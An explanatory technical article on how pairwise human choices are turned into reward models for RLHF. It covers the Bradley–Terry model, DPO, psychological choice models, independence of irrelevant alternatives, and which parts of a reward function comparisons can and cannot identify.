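# How to read human choices between pairs of AI responses when training reward models

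## How a choice between two responses becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their output. Usually, a person called the rater reads two responses to the same request and marks one as better. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a number predicting how raters would judge it. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Developers have to infer the intended reward, which is the evaluation behind the raters' choices, because raters don't write it down. To infer it, they use a choice model, a rule that turns the rewards of the options into the probability of each possible choice. If that rule is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong no matter how many choices they collect.

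The method is older than today's chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no scoring formula, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the ordinary requests people send to a language model. This work produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training procedure became standard.

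### One comparison from start to finish

In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example pair of responses to a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B mentions something about light and the atmosphere "and stuff", and adds that it's basically just physics.

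In the standard procedure, both responses come from the same language model, which developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations, meaning good answers written by people. The model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next.

The rater who compares A with B is usually not the person who asked. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them, and gave them written instructions on what makes an output helpful, truthful and harmless. The raters had to infer what the user meant from the prompt alone, without knowing where the answer would be used. The instructions told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater whose opinion of both responses stayed the same could therefore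 choose a slightly more helpful answer containing a falsehood when labelling training data, and reject it in the evaluation.

If the rater chooses response A over response B, the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen response (A) and the rejected response (B). How much better A seemed, and why, usually isn't used to fit the reward model. Some interfaces do ask for a graded answer. For example, raters for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, used an eight-point scale. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the same course that almost everyone reduces such grades to chosen and rejected before training.

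Ouyang and colleagues saved time by asking raters to rank between four and nine responses at once, then splitting each ranking into every possible pair. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each treated as a choice. These choices cannot contradict one another, since a ranking cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A. They are also far from independent. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if each were a separate observation, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together in one training step.

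### The Bradley–Terry formula and the loss

The reward model is itself a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. It takes in the prompt and one response at a time, although the rater saw both responses side by side. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even though the largest language model it helped to train had 175 billion, because training a reward model of that size was sometimes unstable.

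To connect two separate numbers with one choice, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two responses. Then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve with a long history in the study of choice. The rewards enter only through their difference, the reward gap. Scores of 5 and 4 predict exactly what scores of 1 and 0 predict.

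Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters in fact made. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is for one comparison

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and developers average it over the whole dataset. With natural logarithms it takes these values:

| Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance that the rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
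|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

An untrained reward model that scores the two sky answers equally has a loss of 0.69 on this comparison. Once training has moved A two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. The loss is much higher when a model is confidently wrong. For example, it is 3.05 if the model puts A three points ahead but the rater chose B.

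Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 73 choose A. A gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69, a gap of 1 gives 0.58, and a gap of 3 gives 0.86, because the 27 choices of B now each add a large loss. The best fit is a gap of about 1. So under this model, the size of the gap reflects how often people choose A, which is not obviously the same as how much better A is.

In practice, hardly any pair gets 100 raters. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one person to save money. If the model were fitted to a single choice, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two scores grew, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The rest of the data limits the gap, because the same parameters have to score every other response and raters who saw similar pairs sometimes chose the other way. A predicted 73% is therefore an estimate about pairs that resemble this one.

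### Training the language model on the reward

At this point the raters' work is over, apart from later rounds and evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 prompts without any human labels and had the language model respond to them. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifted the language model towards responses with higher scores. In its basic form the training maximises the average of

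r(response) − β · log[π(response) / π₀(response)]

Here π is the probability that the language model now gives the response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The subtracted term penalizes drift from the starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained only on the kind of responses that raters compared, and its scores become unreliable as responses become less like those.

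Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model of the same size, in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons, so by their own judgment the procedure worked. But quirks in the raters' instructions also seem to have affected the model. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that too many factors were unpredictable and listed several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they at least partly caused this by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows, which led raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn that preference. If they are right, the reward model fitted the raters' choices well enough, but the choices themselves were a problem because they partly reflected this instruction.

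There is also a way to do without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out a method, direct preference optimization (DPO), that trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. For any reward r, the language model that does best on the penalised objective above gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one takes the gap between two responses. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the rewards:

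loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

With β at 0.1, a DPO model that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one has an implied reward gap of 0.14. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts that gap into a 53% probability that the rater prefers the chosen response. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO avoids the errors a reward model makes on unfamiliar responses but keeps the step that converts choices between pairs into a separate score for each response.

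### Why raters compare and do not score

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They report this from experience, without figures. In one experiment, they replaced the human with a program that had access to the true reward, and fitted the reward model to either the program's comparisons or its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Because the program's answers were always consistent, this experiment tested how well a reward model learns from each kind of data, but not how consistently people would score.

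Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Lambert argues that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, and that developers use preferences when no answer can be verified as correct. He gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models. A rater may well prefer one, but it seems less likely that they would give it a 7 and mean the same thing by a 7 the following week.

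A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so it doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred one to the other. A rater who finds A barely better than B leaves the same entry as one who finds B worthless.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by academic statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes two alternatives. In AI feedback, a language model does the rater's job, often using a written list of principles. This costs far less, and the survey cites results in which it matches human feedback on summarising and dialogue. Many systems still keep some human supervision because the AI judge has biases of its own. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. This removes most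 of the noise, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers and does not directly capture tone, helpfulness or safety. Liu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards complement human feedback rather than replace it.

That reading seems fair, though it is hard to confirm from outside. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of training after the initial phase, and very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developers gathered it. There is at least commercial demand for comparisons as a way of evaluating models. Lambert notes that Arena, a company that grew out of a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026. AI feedback also has to be interpreted. An AI judge that picks between two responses produces the same three-part entry as a human,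 and developers can fit the same formula to it, but it is a further question how closely the judge's choices match people's.

### What has to be true for the reward to mean anything

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumptions behind the method back through economics, psychology and control theory, starting with the assumption that human preferences exist at all. Four of these assumptions matter most for a single recorded choice, and the record looks the same whether or not they hold.

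1. The rater has a preference between the two responses. With the sky answers this is hardly in doubt. With the goldfish poems, a rater may have had no view until the question came up. Lambert and colleagues note that some scholars regard preferences less as something people carry around than as a tool for summarising habits, norms and duties.

2. The choice expresses that preference. Raters misread, get tired, or follow an instruction against their own taste. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some of this by assuming that one answer in ten was random, however large the reward gap.

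3. The choice model describes how preferences turn into choices. Bradley–Terry makes definite predictions here. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, the gaps are 1 and 1, they add up to 2, and 88% must choose A over C. Raheja and Pochhi list cycles, where people choose A over B, B over C and yet C over A, among the ways in which human choices break the model. Lambert's own description of it is "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

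4. Choices by different people can go into one pool. The standard formula has no place for who the rater is, which, as Liu and colleagues observe, amounts to assuming that all raters share one way of judging. Ouyang and colleagues tested this within their own team, whose members agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They trained reward models on four-fifths of the raters and predicted the choices of the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so pooling cost little there. But this was a small team of contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom the researchers had picked partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings.

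## Models of how people choose

A rater who sees the same two responses twice may choose differently each time, and two raters may choose differently from each other. The Bradley–Terry formula describes how often this happens, but not why. Psychologists and economists have derived its logistic curve, or one very close to it, from several explanations of how people choose. These explanations make nearly the same predictions for a single pair, but they imply different meanings for a fitted reward. They also work less well when people choose among more than two options or between options that are hard to compare.

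### Thurstone's noisy comparison

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the oldest of these models in 1927. He assumed that each option makes an impression that varies from moment to moment around a fixed value, and that people report whichever impression is stronger at the time. Suppose the variation is normal and independent for the two responses, with the same standard deviation s. The difference between the impressions then has standard deviation s√2, and

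P(A chosen over B) = Φ[(r(A) − r(B)) / (s√2)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. On this account a rater picks the worse response because they misjudge it.

The normal and logistic curves give similar predictions except for very unequal pairs. If both give the better response a 73% chance of being chosen at a reward gap of 1, the normal curve gives 89% at a gap of 2 and 97% at 3, while the logistic gives 88% and 95%. At a gap of 5, about one rater in 1,000 picks the worse response under the normal curve, compared with about one in 150 under the logistic. Mislabelled pairs therefore matter more under Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve. Each choice of the worse response at a gap of 5 adds a loss of 6.9 with the normal curve and 5.0 with the logistic.

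### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should stay the same whatever other options are available. This is a rule for choice probabilities, not a description of what happens in a person's head.

The formula follows quickly, provided every option has some chance of being the one chosen. Pick any option z as a reference, and let v(x) be the odds of choosing x over z. By the axiom, v(x) doesn't depend on the choice set, meaning the options the person is choosing from. Within any choice set, the probabilities must then be proportional to the v's, and they must add up to one, so

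P(x chosen from S) = v(x) / [sum of v(y) over every y in S]

Writing v(x) as exp(r(x)) gives the Bradley–Terry model when S has two members. Luce's derivation restricts how often people can pick the worse response but does not explain why they pick it.

### Random utility

Economists usually derive the same formula by assuming that people always take the option they value most at that moment. Choices look random because the observer can't see part of this value. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of a language model that recommends dinner recipes. Each recipe has a general appeal, and each person also has a private taste for or against it, so someone who picks the less popular recipe hasn't made a mistake.

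A response has total value U = r + ε, where r is its reward and ε is the part we don't observe. Choice probabilities follow the logistic curve if each ε is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. The chance that a draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). We write a for exp(r(A)) and b for exp(r(B)).

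1. The chance that U(B) is below some level t is exp(−b·e^(−t)).
2. The probability density of U(A) at t is a·e^(−t)·exp(−a·e^(−t)).
3. The rater chooses A at level t if U(A) equals t and U(B) is below it. Multiplying the two expressions gives a·e^(−t)·exp(−(a + b)·e^(−t)).
4. To add this up over all t, substitute s = e^(−t). The total is the integral of a·exp(−(a + b)·s) for s from 0 to infinity, which is a/(a + b).

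The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of choosing A over B as a/(a + b), where a and b are the positive strengths of the two options. Luce's rule extends this to more than two options by replacing b with the sum of the strengths of all A's competitors.

The derivation also shows what units the reward is in. A standard Gumbel draw has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a reward gap of 1 means that two responses differ by about 0.8 standard deviations of the invisible part. If that standard deviation doubled, every fitted gap would halve, even if the responses stayed the same.

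### The Boltzmann rule as nearly optimal choice

Researchers who study robots and other agents often write the formula as the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β·r). The number β measures how closely choices follow the reward. (It is unrelated to the β that penalizes drift in RLHF.) Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this rule by assuming that a person chooses well but imperfectly, falling short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues select the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random one, on the grounds that any other would build in extra assumptions about the person. This pattern is the Boltzmann rule, with β equal to zero for a person who picks at random and going to infinity as the shortfall shrinks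 to zero.

For a single pair, however, the average loss alone determines how often the rater chooses each response, so maximum entropy adds nothing. If A is better than B by 1 and the rater loses 0.2 on average, they must be choosing B 20% of the time. If A is better by 2 and the average loss is still 0.2, they must be choosing B 10% of the time. The matching values of β are 1.39 and 1.10, so fixing the same average loss for every pair doesn't produce a fixed β. Using one β throughout a reward model requires assuming instead that the loss is averaged over all the rater's comparisons together. That assumption is plausible, but it makes the derivation a weaker argument for the logistic curve than it first appears.

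Jeon and colleagues also state that every such model needs a choice set. When someone demonstrates a task, the choice set is everything they could have done instead, and researchers have to guess what that includes. A wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. Comparisons avoid this guess because the choice set is the two responses on the screen.

What developers should do with a split vote depends on which of these explanations is right. Suppose 73% of choices go to A. If Thurstone is right, A is better, the other 27% are misjudgements, and the language model should always produce A. If the random utility account is right, B was better for the people who chose it, and always producing A gives them the worse response. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap of 1 in both cases.

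### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Economists call Luce's axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). (Voting theorists use the same name for a related condition on combining many people's rankings, which comes up later with rater disagreement.) The standard counterexample in economics is a commuter who drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint.

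| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, according to IIA | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, realistically | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Under IIA, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at 1 to 1. The commuter doesn't care which bus comes, so the odds between the buses are also 1 to 1, and each option must get a third. This would mean that painting some of the buses blue makes the commuter drive less often. In reality, the commuter still drives on half of the days and splits the other half between the two buses, so the odds of car to red bus rise to 2 to 1. The random utility derivation gets this wrong because it assumes that each option has its own independent ε, when whatever draws the commuter to the red bus on a given morning would also draw them to the blue bus.

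This problem is widespread in text, because almost any response can be paraphrased. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". A language model that samples four answers to one prompt may well produce three with the same meaning.

People also violate IIA when none of the options are duplicates. Suppose raters split evenly between a careful long answer and a less complete short one. Now add a third answer that is as short as the second but contains a mistake. It is clearly worse than the short answer, but it still beats the long one on length. In experiments with consumer goods, adding such an option tends to increase the share of the option that clearly beats it. This is the attraction effect, or decoy effect, which Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, list among the established regularities they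 set out to explain. No random utility model can produce it, whatever the distribution of ε. If the short answer has the highest total value of the three, it also has a higher value than the long one, so adding a third answer cannot increase its share. In the compromise effect, an option gains when a new option puts it in the middle of the range. For example, a medium-length answer that ties with a short one may beat it once a very long answer is added.

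Almost none of this is visible in data from pairs. Testing IIA directly requires comparing the odds between two options as the other options in the choice set change, and a pair has no other options. In the pet example, each of the three possible pairs may split 50–50. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly by giving all three words the same reward, and its predictions fail only when all three are offered at once. Pairs can still be used to check whether the odds multiply correctly from A to B to C, as in the earlier example, where a 73% preference for A over B and for B over C has to give an 88% preference for A over C.

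### What happens with more than two responses

Xu and colleagues first studied the consequences in a simulation with two kinds of message and two kinds of people, each of whom liked one kind of message and was indifferent among messages of that kind. The first kind was preferred by 60% of people, and the starting language model already produced it 80% of the time. When people chose between two messages, both standard RLHF and DPO learned to produce this more popular kind as the data grew, but when people chose from larger sets, both methods learned to produce the less popular kind almost every time.

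For example, suppose people choose among two popular messages and one unpopular one. The 60% who like the popular messages split evenly between them, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The best-fitting reward is then higher for the unpopular message than for either popular one, by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. With only one message of each kind, the popular one would have the higher reward, by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

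Xu and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO fail in this setting if, in choice sets containing both kinds of message, the popular kind's average share of the options is larger than the share of people who prefer it. A language model that is already good at producing what most people want is therefore more likely to trigger the failure. With sets of four and the language model above, the popular kind makes up 66% of the options on average, but only 60% of people prefer it, so training fails. In a mixed pair, each kind always makes up exactly half of the options, so the kind the majority prefers gets the higher reward.

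The researchers then tried real language models on a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a brief answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one response from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the raters, instructing it to favour concise answers 30% of the time and informative answers 70% of the time. The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both sets.

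A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of choices on 1,000 test pairs. One trained on sets of four predicted fewer than 50%, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. As before, three similar answers share 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the brief one gets 30%.

This shows that the failure can occur in a reward model of practical size, but the evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues report one prompt, though they mention similar results on others, and no humans took part. The IIA violation also depends on mixing two tastes. A single rater who wanted brevity three days out of ten would produce the same data, but the study doesn't show that real raters behave this way.

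Most developers collect pairs, so they avoid this failure. Larger choice sets do occur, for example when a customer-service worker picks one of several suggested replies. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert such choices into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. In their three-message example, the conversion doesn't help if people mark only a favourite. The unpopular message beats a given popular one in 40% of cases and loses to it in 30%, so the fitted gap is still 0.29 in the wrong direction. Full rankings solve the problem, because 60% of people rank both popular messages above the unpopular one. InstructGPT's raters gave full rankings, so their data should not have this problem. Attraction and compromise effects may still have influenced the raters, and splitting the rankings into pairs removes the record of which other responses they saw.

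### Options that are hard to compare

Even with just two options, the Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption: the only thing that makes a choice uncertain is a small reward gap. Shubatt and Yang argue that trade-offs also make choices uncertain. They use three phone plans as an illustration:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.00 | $3.45 |
| 2 | $32.00 | $1.60 |
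| 3 | $10.95 | $4.45 |

For a customer who uses about 11.35 gigabytes a month, plans 1 and 2 both cost about $50.16, and plan 3 costs $11.30 more. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that plan 1 beats plan 3 as often as plan 2 does. But plan 1 is obviously better than plan 3, since its monthly fee is only five cents higher and each gigabyte costs a dollar less, whereas comparing plans 2 and 3 requires arithmetic.

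In Shubatt and Yang's model, how easily people can compare two options depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. They tested it on large sets of choices between goods with several attributes, lotteries, and payments at different dates. When the same problem came up again, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their earlier choice at the highest level of trade-off complexity than at the lowest. They also took longer and felt less sure. Closeness in value could not fully explain these differences. The model predicts that in a choice between two options, trade-offs add noise without favouring either option. With three or more, it predicts systematic effects, including the attraction effect, because a decoy is easy to compare with one option and hard to compare with the other.

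Noise that favours neither side can still mislead a reward model. Suppose A⁻ is response A with a spelling mistake added, and B is a different answer. A and A⁻ are easy to compare, and 95% of raters choose A. B is slightly better than both but hard to compare with either, so 60% choose it over A and 65% choose it over A⁻. In each pair, the majority picks the better response. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons always ranks the responses by their total wins. Per 100 comparisons of each pair, A has 135 wins and B has 125, so A gets the higher reward, by 0.15, because it wins so often against its misspelled copy. The reward model therefore predicts that 54% of raters would choose A over B, when 60% actually choose B.

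The numbers in this example are invented, and Shubatt and Yang did not study text. But the problem seems likely to carry over, because raters often have to weigh accuracy against brevity, or caution against usefulness, without the equivalent of a price per gigabyte to help them.

### Regret instead of summed reward

There is also the question of what the reward gap should be a gap in. In the early work on games and robots, researchers assumed that raters prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

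regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation.

Suppose a vehicle loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model applies the same logistic curve to the difference in regret and predicts that 98% of people choose the first clip. When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected result of each action, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

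To test this, they built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step had a small cost that depended on the road surface. There were also coins and roadblocks along the way. People recruited online learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped "can't tell" answers and participants who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers knew the true reward and had told participants what everything was worth, they could test which model predicted the choices better.

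| Model | Average loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret did better, but neither model predicted people's choices well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it gave the observed answer a probability of about 57% (as a geometric mean), compared with 54% for summed reward. In a second and perhaps more convincing analysis, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the clip that left the vehicle in a better position relative to where it began.

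Knox and colleagues also used the human choices to train rewards under each model. With roughly 180 preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With smaller samples, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help it. Without that part, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than random moves.

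The disagreement disappears in ordinary chatbot training, where the entire response counts as a single action, both responses start from the same prompt, and the episode ends when the response is complete. V(start) is then the same for both responses and cancels, and V(end) is zero, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. Knox and colleagues note this special case themselves.

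The assumption that raters judge a response only by what it delivers now stops applying when the conversation continues. Suppose a user's request is ambiguous, and a rater compares a guess with a question about what the user meant. The question delivers little now, but a rater who thinks ahead may prefer it because the next answer will be much better. The same issue arises when raters compare unfinished stretches of work by an AI agent, or finished ones whose outcome depended on luck. Developers then need to know whether raters are judging the result so far, the position it leads to, or the quality of the decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do any of these, and that training and interface design influence which one they do.

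### Reward as the probability of an ideal response

Luce's rule can also be read as a claim about what text a rater would like to see. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues assume that each rater has an implicit preference distribution p\*, which gives a probability to every possible response. The rater chooses A over B with probability p\*(A)/[p\*(A) + p\*(B)]. They prove that the best-fitting reward is then the logarithm of p\* plus a constant, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. Fitting the reward model is therefore a form of density estimation, the task of estimating a distribution from samples. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons of numbers between −10 and 10, a small neural network recovered a two-peaked p\* almost exactly.

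If p\* describes ideal behaviour, developers could train the language model to match it directly instead of pushing the reward as high as possible. If raters follow Luce's rule, DPO's best solution instead gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · p\*^(1/β), where π₀ is the starting model. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so if one response is twice as probable as another under p\*, DPO multiplies its starting odds against the other by 1,024. But if raters judge responses relative to their probability under π₀, with the same β, DPO recovers p\* itself. Both assumptions can lead to the same recorded choices, so developers can't tell from the choices alone whether DPO has matched the raters' ideal or exaggerated it.

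This reading fits text badly if taken literally. A longer text has a lower probability because its probability is the product of more steps, each with a probability below one. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used it as a rater under Luce's rule. It chose short sentences over long ones 97% of the time, although it would almost never generate a short one. When they corrected for length, the figure fell to 5%.

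Xu and colleagues found a related problem in inclusive learning, a method that uses the language model's own probabilities in place of exp(r). Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and there are 10 ways to phrase each. The method produces the first idea 60% of the time, as intended. If there are instead 100 ways to phrase the second idea, the first drops to 13%, even with data from pairs, because every phrasing gets its own share of the probability. Since longer messages have more possible phrasings, Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long responses.

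Dumoulin and colleagues use the density reading mainly to study misspecification, a mismatch between the choice model used in fitting and the way raters actually choose. In their first example, one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. Each comparison goes to one of them at random, and nobody records which. The hot-coffee drinker picks lukewarm over iced, and the iced-coffee drinker picks lukewarm over very hot. A model fitted as if one person made all the choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes.

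Dumoulin and colleagues repeated this with sentences, using one simulated rater who preferred short ones and another who preferred long ones, with a correction for length. The language model trained on their mixed choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either rater would have. When all the choices came from one simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly produced both. In the coffee example, they separated the two tastes without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

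## What comparisons can and cannot determine

Even if every rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and developers could collect enough choices to know the exact probability of every choice between two responses to the same prompt, the data would not fully determine the right reward function. In technical terms, the reward function would not be fully identifiable. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, though some of it changes what the language model learns.

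### The level of the reward

Take any reward function r and add a constant k(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For two responses A and B to x,

[r(A) + k(x)] − [r(B) + k(x)] = r(A) − r(B)

so P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), exactly as before.

No number of comparisons can therefore reveal k(x). Suppose a reward model gives the clear answer about the sky a 3 and the better of the two goldfish poems a 2. These scores don't show that the sky answer is better than the poem, because adding 10 to the reward of both poems would fit the raters' choices equally well. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features. Only features that differ between the two responses affect the choice. The difficulty of the prompt is the same for both, so any weight on it would fit the choices equally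 well.

A trained reward model still gives every response a specific score. The raters' choices don't constrain the overall level of these scores, which depends on the network's initial weights and how it generalises. This does no harm in reinforcement learning, because the language model doesn't choose its prompts and k(x) adds the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt. It does matter if developers compare scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only responses that score above 2 or by looking for the topics with the lowest average score.

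Extra questions about single responses can determine the level of reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a model in which each response has an average reward r and its own spread s, and proves that comparisons can't determine the level of r or the common scale of r and s. Adding two "anchor" questions determines both. Each question has a threshold τ, and the response clears it with probability Φ[(r − τ)/s]. For example, the thresholds might be 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent". If 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, then r/s = 1 and (r − 1)/s = 0, so r and s are both 1. This method requires "acceptable" to mean the same thing for every prompt and every rater, but developers ask for comparisons because they doubt such absolute judgements.

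### Scale and consistency

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B is σ(β × reward gap), where β is the rater's consistency and the reward gap is A's reward minus B's. The probability depends only on the product, so if 88% of choices go to A, the gap could be 2 with a β of 1, or 1 with a β of 2. Developers usually set β to 1, which is a choice of units for reward, like measuring in feet instead of metres.

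The choice is harmless if b is the same everywhere. Suppose raters choose the better answer 88% of the time on both a cooking question and a medical question, but they are twice as consistent about cooking because they know more about it. The true reward gaps are 1 for cooking and 2 for medicine, but the reward model learns a gap of 2 for both. Under the drift penalty β, the best language model makes each response's probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), as shown in the derivation of DPO. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the better cooking answer should end up 2.7 times as likely as the worse one, but it ends up 7.4 times as likely. Doubling β would correct this, but it would also make the better medical answer only 2.7 times as likely when it should be 7.4 times, so no single β is right for both questions.

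### Errors as a source of information

If a rater never errs and always chooses A over B and B over C, rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit the choices, and so do 10, 2 and 0, or any other numbers in the same order. Raters who sometimes choose the worse response reveal more, because the logistic curve converts the rate of such choices into a gap between the two rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) that error-free comparisons fit more reward functions than comparisons with logistic errors do.

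Whether comparisons can show how strongly raters prefer one response to another depends on the exact form of the raters' errors. If a rater picks the worse response 10% of the time, however far apart the two responses are, the choices reveal only which response is better. To infer strength, developers have to assume that errors become rarer as the gap grows, along a curve of known shape. They can check the shape in part by testing whether the gap between responses A and B plus the gap between B and C equals the gap between A and C. But even a curve that passes this check may measure how easily raters can tell two responses apart, which may differ from how much they care about the difference. For example, nearly all raters may reject a misspelled copy of an answer, although the mistake hardly matters to them.

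Knowing the order of the responses is not enough for the usual training, because the result also depends on how far apart their rewards are. With β = 1 and three responses that start out equally likely, rewards of 3, 2 and 0 lead to a language model that gives the best response 71% of the time. Rewards of 10, 2 and 0 keep the same order but lead to a model that gives the best response more than 99.9% of the time.

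Some methods try to work without knowing how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) assumes only that people are more likely to prefer whatever has the higher reward, without specifying how that likelihood depends on the difference in reward. The algorithm estimates which of two ways of behaving has the higher value, but not by how much. That can be enough to improve a system step by step, but it doesn't produce a reward that developers could use elsewhere.

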